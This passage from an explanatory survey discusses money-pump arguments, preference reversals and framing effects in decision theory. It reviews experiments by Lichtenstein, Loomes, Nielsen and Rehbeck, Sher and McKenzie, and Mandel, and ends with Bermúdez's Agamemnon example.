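A later experiment complicates this reading. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that Cherry and Shogren repeated the study in 2007 and found that people who had been through a money pump later put lower values on low-probability gambles, even when they weren't choosing between bets. Hypothetical examples of money pumps worked as well as real losses. The participants may have learned to value long shots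 more accurately, or just that it is safer to name a low price. Either lesson would reduce reversals without requiring anyone to compare prices with choices.

People can also revise their prices without losing anything. Kim and Hoffman, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, let people watch the bets being played before they made any decisions. Afterwards, those who chose the P-bet also gave it the higher price on average. The usual reversals became less common but still outnumbered reversals in the opposite direction.

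### Markets without a money pump

Some economists expect repeated buying and selling to make people's choices more consistent, even though most people never meet a trader who exploits their inconsistencies one by one. Shogren (2008) argues that people become more rational when they are exposed to institutions that reward rational choices and punish irrational ones.

Early auction experiments supported this view. In *Individual valuation, market valuation, and the preference reversal phenomenon*, MacDonald and Huth (1989) had people sell bets in repeated auctions. The opening prices produced reversals like those Grether and Plott had found, but the dollar size of the reversals had fallen significantly by the end. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), the usual pattern appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds, people's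 bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the usual reversals were no longer more common than the opposite ones. Repeating the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak pricing task did not have this effect.

These were second-price auctions, in which the seller who asks least sells at the second-lowest asking price. The market price is therefore at the low end of what people ask. Sellers who are unsure what a bet is worth may move their asking prices towards the market price in the next round, and since $-bets leave the most room for high prices, their prices will fall the most. Reversals would then decline because sellers were copying one another. Loomes and colleagues call this a shaping effect, and note that asking prices in Cox and Grether's auctions followed earlier market prices.

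To reduce this bias, Loomes and colleagues used the median bid or asking price as the market price, so that copying would pull high and low prices equally towards the middle. They divided 175 students into groups of five or seven, who traded two bets, a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4. Each auction ran for six rounds, and at the end each student chose between the bets.

| | First round | Sixth round |
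|---|---|---|
| Selling prices: usual reversals | 49 | 42 |
| Selling prices: opposite reversals | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices: usual reversals | 39 | 41 |
| Buying prices: opposite reversals | 10 | 12 |

The pattern became less lopsided with selling prices, but the total number of reversals rose from 59 to 61. Almost nothing changed with buying prices. The same six rounds did shrink the gap between buying and selling prices, so the students were responding to the market in some way.

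Markets may fail to correct people partly because a wrong price often costs nothing. As in the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak method, a seller who asks too much loses only when the market price falls between her asking price and the bet's value to her. At any other market price, she learns nothing. Even when she does lose, she has to notice that she would have preferred to sell, whereas a money pump makes the loss much more obvious.

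### Objections to the money pump

A person who foresees the trades can refuse them. The student noticed that he was losing money before Lichtenstein made her last offer. If he had looked ahead, he would have seen that paying 550 points for A would leave him with 401, and he could have declined the first trade without changing any of his answers. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, agrees that foresight defeats the standard pump. A person with circular preferences can reason backwards from the last offer (backward induction) and stop before any loss.

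But other pumps exploit a person's foresight, and the student's answers are enough to build one. Suppose he owns B, and a trader plans to offer him A in exchange. If the student refuses, the trader will offer him 500 points for B. Before making either offer, the trader proposes to go away in return for one point.

The student reasons backward from the last offer. He values B at 400, so he would take the 500 points for it. If he refused A, he would therefore end up with 500 points, and he values A at 550, so he would accept A. But he would rather keep B and lose a point than have A, so he pays the trader a point to leave. He could have kept B without paying by refusing both offers, and the offer he paid to avoid was 500 points for a bet that can't pay more than 400.

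The student could escape this pump by resolving at the start to refuse A and sticking to that plan. But he would then have to turn A down when the trader offered it, even though at that moment he prefers it to the 500 points that will follow. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds in his 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* that this way out looks much less attractive once its defenders spell out what it requires.

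The dispute is about a principle called decision-tree separability, which holds that whether an option is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point, not on her earlier plans or the chances she has passed up. A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that this rules out the sensible strategy of looking at the final outcome and committing to a plan. The title overstates the assumption, since a person can remember her plan and still ask why it should bind her now. But anyone who thinks that making a plan gives a person a reason to carry it out can reject separability, and with it the money pumps designed to work against people with foresight.

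A different objection is that the trader has to control the questions. Lichtenstein got the student to agree to pay 550 points for A by reminding him of his price. If she had asked him to choose between A and 550 points, he might well have taken the points, and the pump would not have started. In most of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman diagnosed, people did choose a sum of money over a $-bet that they had priced above it. Loomes and colleagues add that outside the laboratory people usually meet open money pumping only in confidence tricks. People protect themselves with simple rules that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door.

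The trader in the beef example must also choose each label, keep the shopper from thinking about the old one, and find her willing to trade again just after he has relabelled the beef.

Defenders can reply that it doesn't matter whether anyone ever makes these offers. In their view, the money pump shows what is already wrong with the person's attitudes, because she approves of every step towards a result that she considers worse than where she began. This reply makes the argument less dependent on someone exploiting her, but also much less persuasive. If the money is only an illustration, defenders need some other reason to think that such attitudes are irrational.

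Levy discusses a related difficulty, which is that people can often escape exploitation without resolving the irrationality that the pump is supposed to reveal. Someone who never trades can't be exploited through her circular preferences, but she still has them. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by having the trader present all the offers at once, so that there is no later offer to foresee. Levy argues that similar objections apply to this version.

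In *On money pumps* (2001), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and proved that behaviour can meet the definition while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. The student, for example, could adopt a rule of never exchanging a bet he has paid for. He would still choose B over A and price A higher, but Lichtenstein's pump would stop after the first trade.

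This rule makes him refuse a swap for a bet he prefers. Cubitt and Sugden therefore added a requirement they call maximal opportunism, but found that inconsistent behaviour can satisfy that as well. They needed two further conditions to derive a consistent ranking of options. The wish to avoid sure losses is therefore not enough to establish invariance, and a defender has to justify the extra conditions too.

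Some critics argue instead that being exploitable by a money pump cannot be a sign of irrationality, because an infinite series of offers can exploit even a person who obeys expected utility theory. Gustafsson replies that such a person avoids the loss by using foresight. This reply succeeds only if foresight is a legitimate defence, so he also needs money pumps that work against people with circular preferences who use foresight.

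Even a successful pump shows only that the person needs to change at least one answer, not which one. The student could lower his price for A or start choosing A over B. Raising his price for B above 550 would also make his answers consistent, though that price would be absurd for a bet that pays at most 400. Experience with real losses seems to lead people to lower their prices, but the argument doesn't require that particular change.

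### What the student would change

The other argument for invariance appeals to people's own judgment. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky discussed the idea that the better people understand a truly rational principle, the more willing they should be to accept it. McKenzie and colleagues call this the "understanding/acceptance principle" and trace its spirit to the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" in reversing one of his own preferences.

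The student in Lichtenstein's interview was harder to convince. When she pointed out that he had chosen one bet and priced the other higher, he found it "kind of strange" but had "no qualms", and he doubted that she could persuade him it was irrational. But the money pump made him laugh at his own reasoning. He agreed that his answers didn't fit together and said he might change something.

He then considered each answer in turn. His price for B seemed right to him. Lichtenstein told him that lowering his price for A to 399 or less would make his answers consistent, but he said he wouldn't really be willing to part with A for that. He also said he wouldn't be happier playing A than B. He accepted the criticism of his three answers as a set but changed none of them.

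This is weak support for the claim that people endorse procedure invariance on reflection. Lichtenstein acknowledged pressing him hard, which makes his agreement weaker evidence for the claim and his resistance stronger evidence against it. But his explanation of the 550 suggests an error that neither of them mentioned. He described A as roughly a one-in-three chance of winning, and a third of 1,600 is about 533, which leaves out the 25-in-36 chance of losing 150 points. Including that loss brings the expected value down to 385, and pricing the bet that way would have removed the reversal. He might have changed his mind more readily if someone had shown him the error in his price.

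### Letting a rule choose

One student's reactions don't show what people in general would accept. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first asked participants whether they wanted to have certain rules determine their choices. For example, under the transitivity rule, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically receive A when the options were A and C. A participant who declined the rule would make that choice herself. The answers could affect participants' earnings, so anyone who accepted a rule just to sound reasonable risked earning less.

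The participants then chose between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. Finally, they saw every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. For each one, they could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or leave the conflict unresolved.

People might accept any rule an experimenter offers them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule. For instance, the opposite of transitivity says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. About 85% of participants accepted the standard rules, and about 10% accepted the opposites. Accepting a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not accept it, a difference that could be due to chance.

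Across the 468 conflicts with the standard rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. They left 37% of the conflicts as they were. The results differed widely between rules:

| Rule | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: make the same choice whenever a pair recurs | 79% | 0% | 13% |
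| Irrelevant alternatives: the best of three options is also the better of any two that include it | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a part that two gambles share does not affect the choice | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one does not affect the choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance: take the gamble with better chances of a larger prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |

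None of these rules is description invariance or procedure invariance. The consistency rule comes closest, since it forbids different answers to the same question. But it doesn't cover changes in wording or task, and a person could accept it while insisting that pricing an option and choosing between options are different questions. Transitivity matters for preference reversals, though most of them seem to have another cause.

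The result for stochastic dominance suggests that people may leave a violation unchanged even when they accept the rule. It was the most popular of the six rules, accepted by 90% of participants, yet they left nearly half of their violations in place. Few people would defend a preference for worse chances, so they probably did not see how the rule applied, or did not want to spend more effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. In a version of the experiment where people paid $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of the first conflicts they saw unresolved and 65% of the last.

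Their online experiment, with 500 participants, tested only independence. People who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and gave up the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and gave up the rule in 30%. If better understanding leads people to accept a rule, the second group should have been more willing to follow it.

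### The replication

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data. The original comparison had combined all six rules, which gave more weight to rules with more test questions and to people with more violations. It had also treated several answers from one person as if they came from different people. After correcting for these problems, Bayle and colleagues still found that people preferred the standard rules to their opposites. But irrelevant alternatives and transitivity were the only rules for which people were more likely to revise their choices to fit the standard rule than to fit its opposite.

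This negative result means little for the consistency rule, because only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite rule, which left seven violations for comparison. The 79% who revised their choices to be consistent may well have seen their original choices as mistakes, but the experiment can't rule out that they would have deferred to almost any rule they had accepted.

The evidence against independence is stronger. Bayle and colleagues cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study, in which people kept violating independence after reading arguments for it, and a 2024 experiment by Humphrey and Kruse that found the same. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) infers from such persistence that people regard their violations as rational. That inference is too strong if some of them are tired or haven't understood the rule. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people find it hard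 to spot violations of independence and dominance because both rules involve combining gambles.

They also ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about irrelevant alternatives. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. This confirms the original finding, but the effect is much smaller than in the laboratory data, where the figures were 71% and 17%. The online participants also seem to have been less discriminating, since 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite. At least 29% must have accepted both, although the two rules require contradictory choices.

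### Asking people about wording

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1984 that people who see their conflicting answers to the disease problem are typically puzzled. They said such people want to keep both answers but also want to obey invariance, much as the student did with his bets. Kahneman repeated this claim in his 2002 Nobel biography. McKenzie and colleagues object that neither text gives data on how many people feel this way, and report three experiments of their own.

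One described a patient whose doctor could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements are equivalent. Some participants also read an argument that the wording should not matter, some read one that a doctor's wording may reveal the doctor's opinion, and some read both. Just over half said that it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and neither argument made a significant difference. This result does not count against description invariance in every setting, because a patient has reason to care what her doctor thinks.

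In another experiment, participants rated how lean or fatty some ground beef was after reading "85% lean" and again after reading "15% fat". 45% of them gave two different ratings. When they saw both descriptions together and could revise their ratings, 15% of participants did so, most of them to make the two equal. Participants then rated how reasonable it was to respond differently to the two labels, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, and rated it again after reading arguments on both sides.

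| | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Those who had given different ratings | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Those who had given the same rating | 3.3 | 4.4 |

Only 2% changed their ratings of the beef after reading the arguments. Most of the change in opinion came from people who had rated the beef the same under both labels and now thought it somewhat less unreasonable to rate it differently. The people who had given different ratings did not wish they had answered otherwise, although Kahneman's account would lead one to expect that they would. They may have been defending what they had just done.

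The third experiment used a version of the disease problem and an argument against invariance that did not depend on a speaker's hidden opinion. According to this argument, a complex problem can have more than one reasonable answer, and different descriptions may bring out different goals. About 20% of participants switched between the sure option and the gamble when the wording changed. Participants also rated how reasonable it was to give different responses, on a scale from −3 (least reasonable) to 3 (most reasonable). The average rating was 1.3 among those who switched and 0.1 among the others. The arguments for and against invariance had almost no effect on these ratings.

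McKenzie and colleagues caution that other wordings of the arguments might have persuaded more people. The third experiment's results cover only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a difficult question about the arguments. This makes it harder to dismiss their replies as confusion, but it also makes the sample less typical. Under Kahneman's lenient test from 2000, which lets choosers decide whether they made a mistake, many of those who switched did nothing wrong.

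## When equivalent descriptions carry different information

People who rate ground beef as leaner when the label reads "85% lean" than when it reads "15% fat" may have a good reason. Both labels are true, but the seller chose which one to print. If sellers tend to mention the fat when there is a lot of it, a shopper who reads "15% fat" can infer from the wording that 15% is probably high for ground beef.

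The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie turned this observation into an objection to description invariance. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, they distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two statements are logically equivalent if the truth of each guarantees the truth of the other. They are information equivalent if the listener can learn nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them. Sher and McKenzie use the term "information leakage" for cases where she can learn something relevant from that choice.

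Anyone who knows that 80% of patients survive can work out that 20% die, so whatever follows from one statement also follows from the other. Sher and McKenzie accept this, but they point out that it applies only to someone who knows the bare fact and not how it was stated. A patient also knows which statement her doctor made, and if she knows how doctors talk, she can draw different conclusions from hearing "80% survive" than from hearing "20% die".

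Sher and McKenzie therefore propose a weaker principle, that information-equivalent descriptions should yield the same preference. Violations of this principle are harder to prove. A researcher can usually check logical equivalence by reading the two statements. But Sher and McKenzie note in their encyclopedia entry *Framing Effects* that checking information equivalence requires evidence about how speakers choose their words.

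### Full cups and empty cups

Information leaks when a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions depends partly on a fact that neither description states, and listeners infer that fact from the choice. Sher and McKenzie propose that this fact is often a reference point, such as a thing's earlier state or its usual level. Speakers tend to mention whichever quantity has risen above its reference point, so a listener can infer that the quantity used to be lower or is usually lower.

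*On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* warns against confusing the reference point in information leakage with the one in prospect theory. In information leakage, the listener tries to infer the speaker's reference point, whereas in prospect theory the reference point is the chooser's own.

In 2003 McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson tested the first step by asking people to describe a four-ounce cup that held two ounces of water. According to Joyful Public Speaking's *Is the glass half full or half empty?* (2018), a blog post that adds percentages to the paper's summary, 88% called the cup half full when it had started empty. When it had started full, 31% called it half full and 69% called it half empty.

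For the second step, other participants read about a woman called Mary who leaves her kitchen and comes back to find that the contents of a glass have changed. She describes the glass as it is now, and the participants judge whether it was full or empty before. Fisher (2020), in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension*, reports the share who answered that it had been full:

| Water now in the glass | Mary says how full it is | Mary says how empty it is |
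|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 35% | 94% |
| One half | 50% | 80% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 79% |

In every row, people were more likely to think the glass had been full when Mary said how empty it was, though the difference in the last row fell just short of statistical significance.

People who answer a direct question about Mary's glass may guess what the researchers expect. Sher and McKenzie avoided this problem by giving each participant two clear cups, one full of water and one empty. They asked the participant, "just to get things started", to pour water from one to the other and put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups then held the same amount, so either would do. Participants chose the cup that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Questionnaires afterwards showed that they had not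 guessed the purpose.

*The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* reports a Dutch replication of the pouring experiment. Of the people asked for the empty glass, 84% handed over the one they had emptied. Of those asked for the full glass, 60% handed over the one they had filled.

Speakers follow the same pattern when describing dice rolls. Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and report the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted each die towards either its rare or its common colour. Among participants who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% reported the number of blacks if black was the rare colour on the die, compared with 36% if it was the common one.

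When the material is less vivid, readers are less likely to infer that the share mentioned in a text has risen. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components in Static and Dynamic Descriptions* (2021) describes a Dutch test with sixteen scenarios, such as the shares of healthy and unhealthy fats in supermarket products. Readers made this inference in 58% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

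Speakers have other reasons for choosing a word. People generally prefer "full" to "empty", whether the glass started out full or empty. The same 2021 paper found that they mostly mention the larger share when describing a situation, but the growing share when describing a change. In Japan, Honda, Shirasuna and colleagues (2018), in *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, showed people photographs of nearly empty or nearly full glasses before asking them to describe a half-full one. Those who had seen nearly empty glasses were more likely to call it full, and most didn't realise that the photographs had influenced them. A listener could learn from their wording which photographs they had seen, but nothing about the glass. Listeners should infer less from a speaker's choice of words when more such influences affect it.

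### How much "half empty" should change a listener's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows what a listener can learn. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the cup started full or empty, and knows how the speakers in the 2003 experiment talked. They said "half empty" 69% of the time if the cup had started full, and 12% of the time if it had started empty. When she hears "half empty", the probability that the cup started full becomes

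(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.85.

If she hears "half full" instead, it becomes

(0.5 × 0.31) / (0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.26.

The two phrases describe the same amount of water, but one should move her estimate from 50% to 85% and the other should move it to 26%. If she still says 50% after hearing either one, she is ignoring evidence. More generally, Sher and McKenzie show that if speakers are more likely to use one description when some condition holds than when it doesn't, the condition is more probable after a listener hears that description than after she hears the alternative.

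"Half empty" is stronger evidence than "half full" of how the cup started, because people seldom say "half empty" of a cup that started empty. They are almost six times as likely to say it of a cup that started full. They are less than three times as likely to say "half full" of a cup that started empty as of one that started full. The answers about Mary's glass show the same imbalance. After "half empty", 80% of people inferred that the glass had been full, but after "half full" they split evenly.

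The even split is odd because, according to the calculation, most listeners should have answered "empty". Perhaps they started with an estimate above 50% that the glass had been full, since a glass on a kitchen table often starts full before people drink from it. A listener who started at 74% would end up at 50% after hearing "half full" and at 94% after hearing "half empty". But listeners may also have given too little weight to Mary's wording, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

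### From inferences to preferences

What a glass held earlier rarely matters to anyone's choice. An inference from the wording can explain why people prefer "85% lean" beef only if it concerns something they care about. A patient who doesn't know how many people usually survive an illness can learn something from a doctor who mentions survival rather than death. McKenzie and Nelson found that people were more likely to think an old treatment had a lower survival rate than a new one when they read that 50% of patients survived under the new treatment than when they read that 50% died.

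McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Leong and others that connects such inferences to preferences. One group read that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" or "missed 60% of his shots", and valued him more highly when the wording was "made". A second group read the same sentences and estimated how well a typical player shoots. Those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group read the player's complete record, shots made and shots missed, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They valued the player more highly if the estimate came from someone who had read "made".

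The third group never saw a one-sided description, so the inference alone was enough to produce the effect. This doesn't prove that the same inference caused the effect in the first group, but a second experiment gives some evidence that it did. People who knew a lot about basketball, and so had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect for a player's free throws, but they were as susceptible as everyone else to the wording of a medical problem. Fisher notes that the basketball effect did not disappear even among these people, so something else may contribute.

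An older explanation is that people judge the beef or the treatment more favourably because "lean" and "survive" call up pleasant thoughts. Such associations can't explain the results with cups, because pleasant thoughts about fullness give people no reason to think that a cup started empty. They could still affect judgments alongside inference when one of the words is more pleasant than the other.

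Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of something. In a 1989 study, people allotted more money to a research team when they read about its 30 successes in 50 projects than when they read about its 20 failures. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe one of two teams with identical records, one brilliant and one incompetent, and participants were more likely to mention successes when describing the brilliant team. A manager who hears about a team's successes could therefore take the wording as a recommendation. Fisher objects that the materials described the brilliant team's failures as "valiant" and the incompetent team's successes as merely "adequate". Participants may have chosen "success" or "failure" according to which word fitted the projects better, without meaning to recommend anyone.

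### When the speaker has no choice, or is an opponent

If people infer something from a speaker's choice of words, they should stop doing so when the speaker had no choice, and they should be wary of an opponent's wording. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, tested both predictions in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. The experiments used options that a speaker can describe in two ways, such as a 90% chance of winning or a 10% chance of losing. The first wording might suggest that the listener should take the risk.

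The framing effect consistently shrank when the speaker and listener were competing instead of cooperating, both when each person saw one wording and when each saw both. Association doesn't readily explain this result, since "winning" is a pleasant word whoever says it.

Limiting the speaker's freedom to choose the wording made much less difference. It reduced the framing effect only occasionally, mainly when the same people saw both wordings. This is a problem for the information leakage account, because a speaker who has to say "90% chance of winning" reveals nothing extra through the wording, and a listener who understands the situation has no reason to respond to it. People may be applying a habit that works in ordinary conversation without checking whether it fits the case. If so, the habit is sensible, but some of the responses it produces are hard to justify.

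A listener can also infer correctly what a speaker believes and then give that belief too much weight. The sentence "girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the groups are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 American adults a report on test scores that used either this order or the reverse, then asked which group was naturally better at math. When asked what had shaped their answer, about 70% cited these sentences.

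| | Chose boys when boys were the standard | Chose boys when girls were the standard |
|---|---|---|
| People who cited the sentences | 51% | 29% |
| People who did not | 77% | 35% |

People who were better at working out a writer's beliefs from such sentences were more likely to choose the group that served as the standard. They may well have been right about the writer, but a writer's word order is poor evidence against the report's finding, based on scores from about seven million students, that girls and boys did equally well. Participants who noticed the influence of the sentences resisted it more, though in a second experiment this held only when the sentences invoked a stereotype. A framing effect is therefore justified only if the wording leaks information that is good evidence for the judgment.

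### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

The disease problem is harder to explain by information leakage, because it describes both options the same way. If "saved" leaks information, that information must favour the sure option over the gamble. Sher and McKenzie looked for this in an unpublished experiment. Participants read complete descriptions of the two programmes, said which they preferred, and then chose words to describe them to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described it by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

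This suggests that "200 people will be saved" can reveal a speaker's preference for the sure option. However, participants tended to describe the gamble as a chance that 600 people would be saved and a chance that 600 would die, which combines the two wordings that the disease problem presents separately. Sher and McKenzie called the evidence preliminary, and in 2025 McKenzie and colleagues still did not consider leakage well established for problems of this kind.

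Another objection is that people don't understand the two versions as logically equivalent. People often read a number as a minimum. For example, "you need $20 to get in" doesn't exclude people with $30. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure option might save more than 200, while if "400 people will die" means at least 400, it might save fewer than 200. It would then be sensible to choose the sure option in the first version and the gamble in the second.

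The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014, in experiments that Fisher describes in detail. One used a scenario in which 600 people were stranded in a war zone. Mandel put "exactly", "at least" or nothing before the number in the sure option. The table shows the share of participants who chose that option.

| Word before the number | Described by lives saved | Described by deaths | Difference |
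|---|---|---|---|
| At least | 91.7% | 32.5% | 59.2 points |
| None | 57.9% | 26.3% | 31.6 points |
| Exactly | 59.0% | 43.2% | 15.8 points |

The difference with "exactly" was not statistically significant. In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the number. Of those who read the usual incomplete description of the sure option, 64% answered "at least". The framing effect appeared among people who gave this answer, but not among those who answered "exactly". Mandel concluded that, for most people, the two sure options describe different events.

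The difference of 15.8 points is still half the usual size in that experiment, and a larger sample might have made it significant. DeKay's complete descriptions, which should also prevent the "at least" reading, left a difference of about ten points. The "at least" row is weak evidence on its own, because those words make the two sure options different. People also chose before they reported how they had understood the number, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

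Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the test in *Exactly* (2013), a post on the research blog Data Colada, and still found the framing effect with "exactly" in the wording. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. Over the latest two years, with 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 lives for sure and 25% chose to let 400 people die for sure. Mandel replied that the replication had problems with its method and interpretation.

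In 2016 Chick and colleagues went further and trained participants to treat the numbers as exact. They tested people's understanding before and after the choices and excluded anyone who made a mistake. The framing effect persisted among the 41 of 81 people who passed in one experiment and the 154 of 291 who passed in another. Fisher argues that if nearly half the participants couldn't keep to the exact reading after careful instruction, many people in ordinary experiments probably don't adopt it either. But the tests also covered the probabilities, so some people may have failed for other reasons.

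Evidence from outside framing research suggests that people usually take numbers as exact. In a 2015 study by Panizza and colleagues, a cook asked participants to point to a child who had "two of the paperclips" when one child had three and the other had none. In plain requests like this, 89% of responses rejected both children, although the child with three had at least two. McKenzie and colleagues add that similar framing effects occur with money, and that someone told she will receive a definite sum is unlikely to think she might receive more.

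Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, correctly argues that researchers can infer nothing about rationality from people's different responses to descriptions that are not equivalent. But the evidence doesn't show that the "at least" reading is common enough to explain the whole effect. The results better fit Fisher's conclusion that this reading contributes to the effect but isn't necessary for it.

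### When a framing effect is an error

McKenzie and colleagues use the psychologist David Funder's 1987 distinction between errors and mistakes. An error violates a rational standard in a laboratory task, while a mistake does harm in ordinary life. In a well-known drawing of two tables, one tabletop looks longer than the other, though both have the same shape on the page. Seeing the drawn tabletops as different is an error, but it comes from a habit of interpreting depth that serves people well with real tables.

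Information leakage could work in a similar way. Experimenters assign wordings at random, so the wording in an experiment tells participants nothing about the beef or the treatment. Participants usually don't know this, and outside the laboratory they would often be right to treat a speaker's words as a clue. McKenzie and colleagues go further than Funder's distinction requires. They argue that most framing effects aren't even errors, because description invariance is a sound standard only under two conditions:

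- the descriptions convey the same relevant information
- a rational person's preferences are complete, so that for any two options she either prefers one or finds them exactly as good as each other

If both conditions hold and a person's preferences are transitive, there will nearly always be a single best option, and the wording can't change which one it is. So someone who chooses differently under two wordings must have chosen a worse option at least once. The exception is an exact tie, as in the disease problem for someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors. Such ties are rare because any small improvement breaks them. Someone who finds a hat exactly as good as $15 must prefer $15.01 to the hat.

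McKenzie and colleagues see no reason why rational people should have such precise values. Someone may value the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 and have no preference between the hat and $15, or between the hat and $16. The same thing happens when she has only a rough idea of how much one quality matters compared with another. Suppose she thinks a point of comfort is worth between two and three points of style, and compares these chairs:

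| | Comfort | Style | Total if comfort counts double | Total if comfort counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair A | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Chair B | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 |
| Chair C | 4 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 19.5 |

Chair A is better than B at either weight, so she should choose it over B however the seller describes them. But her values don't determine how A compares with C. If she takes A under one description and C under another, neither choice conflicts with her values.

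If patients' preferences are incomplete, invariance loses much of its appeal for researchers. An experimenter seldom knows which treatment is best for a particular patient. Invariance seems to make that knowledge unnecessary, because conflicting answers show that something has gone wrong whichever treatment is better. When preferences are incomplete, conflicting answers no longer show that something has gone wrong, and the experimenter has to find out what the patient wants.

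The argument excuses a change of choice only when the person's values leave the options unranked, and an experiment that finds a framing effect doesn't usually establish this. It also doesn't explain why the wording pushes people in a predictable direction. If their values favoured neither programme in the disease problem, they could as easily have chosen the gamble when they read about lives saved. A psychological theory still has to explain why most of them choose the certain option instead.

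### What a question can tell the person who answers it

McKenzie and colleagues extend both parts of the argument to procedure invariance, since the way someone asks a question can also convey information. If a form enrols people in a scheme unless they opt out, they may infer that the form's designer recommends joining. A shopper who sees an unfamiliar lamp on its own may not know whether its 20-hour battery is good. If she sees it beside one that lasts ten hours, she has a clue about what is normal, so her opinion of the first lamp can reasonably change.

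A request for a selling price could also be informative, because it suggests that somebody might want to buy and may lead the owner to think about the going rate. When the woman who kept her guitar says that her bicycle is worth $200, she may be reporting what bicycles sell for. In a pricing experiment with random offers, subjects might take the range of offers as a hint about what the experimenter thinks a bet is worth. An upper limit of $10 couldn't sensibly raise the price of a P-bet that pays at most $4, but it could raise the price of a $-bet that pays $16.

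Such hints probably explain little of the classic preference reversal. People who price a bet know its chances and payoffs, so they don't have to guess at any hidden quality. Reversals also occurred in experiments without random offers and in others with no mention of a sale.

Incomplete preferences offer a better defence. Suppose a person has no clear preference between a $-bet and any sum from $3 to $9, or between a P-bet and any sum from $3.50 to $3.90. Her values don't rank the bets, so she can reasonably choose the P-bet. If someone then asks for a selling price, she may name $9 for the $-bet to avoid selling too cheaply. The same caution would raise her price for the P-bet to only $3.90, because its range is narrower.

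However, the ranges would have to be very wide to account for Loomes and Pogrebna's results. When their participants stated a value for the $-bet directly, it was on average almost three times the value their choices implied. A person can be that unsure what a simple bet is worth without violating any rule of rational choice. But the instructions did not ask participants to sell the bet, so caution about selling cannot explain why they named such high values, and the defence is incomplete without another reason.

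## When a person has reasons on both sides

Information leakage excuses a framing effect when a person learns something new from the wording. In a 2022 article, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued that even a person who learns nothing from either of two descriptions, and knows that both fit the same outcome, can rationally value the outcome differently under each.

### Agamemnon at Aulis

One of his main examples comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy to avenge the abduction of Helen when the wind drops at Aulis and the ships can't leave. Two eagles swoop down and eat a pregnant hare, and the prophet Calchas takes this as a sign that the goddess Artemis is angry about the innocent people who will die at Troy. The wind will return only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. If he refuses, he fails his ships and his allies.

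Bermúdez attributes two preferences to him:

- Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people.
- Agamemnon prefers failing his ships and people to murdering his daughter.

Agamemnon knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. He hasn't missed a fact or miscalculated, but each description draws his attention to a reason that the other leaves in the background. The first presents the killing as a duty to a goddess and an army, and the second as a terrible wrong to his child.

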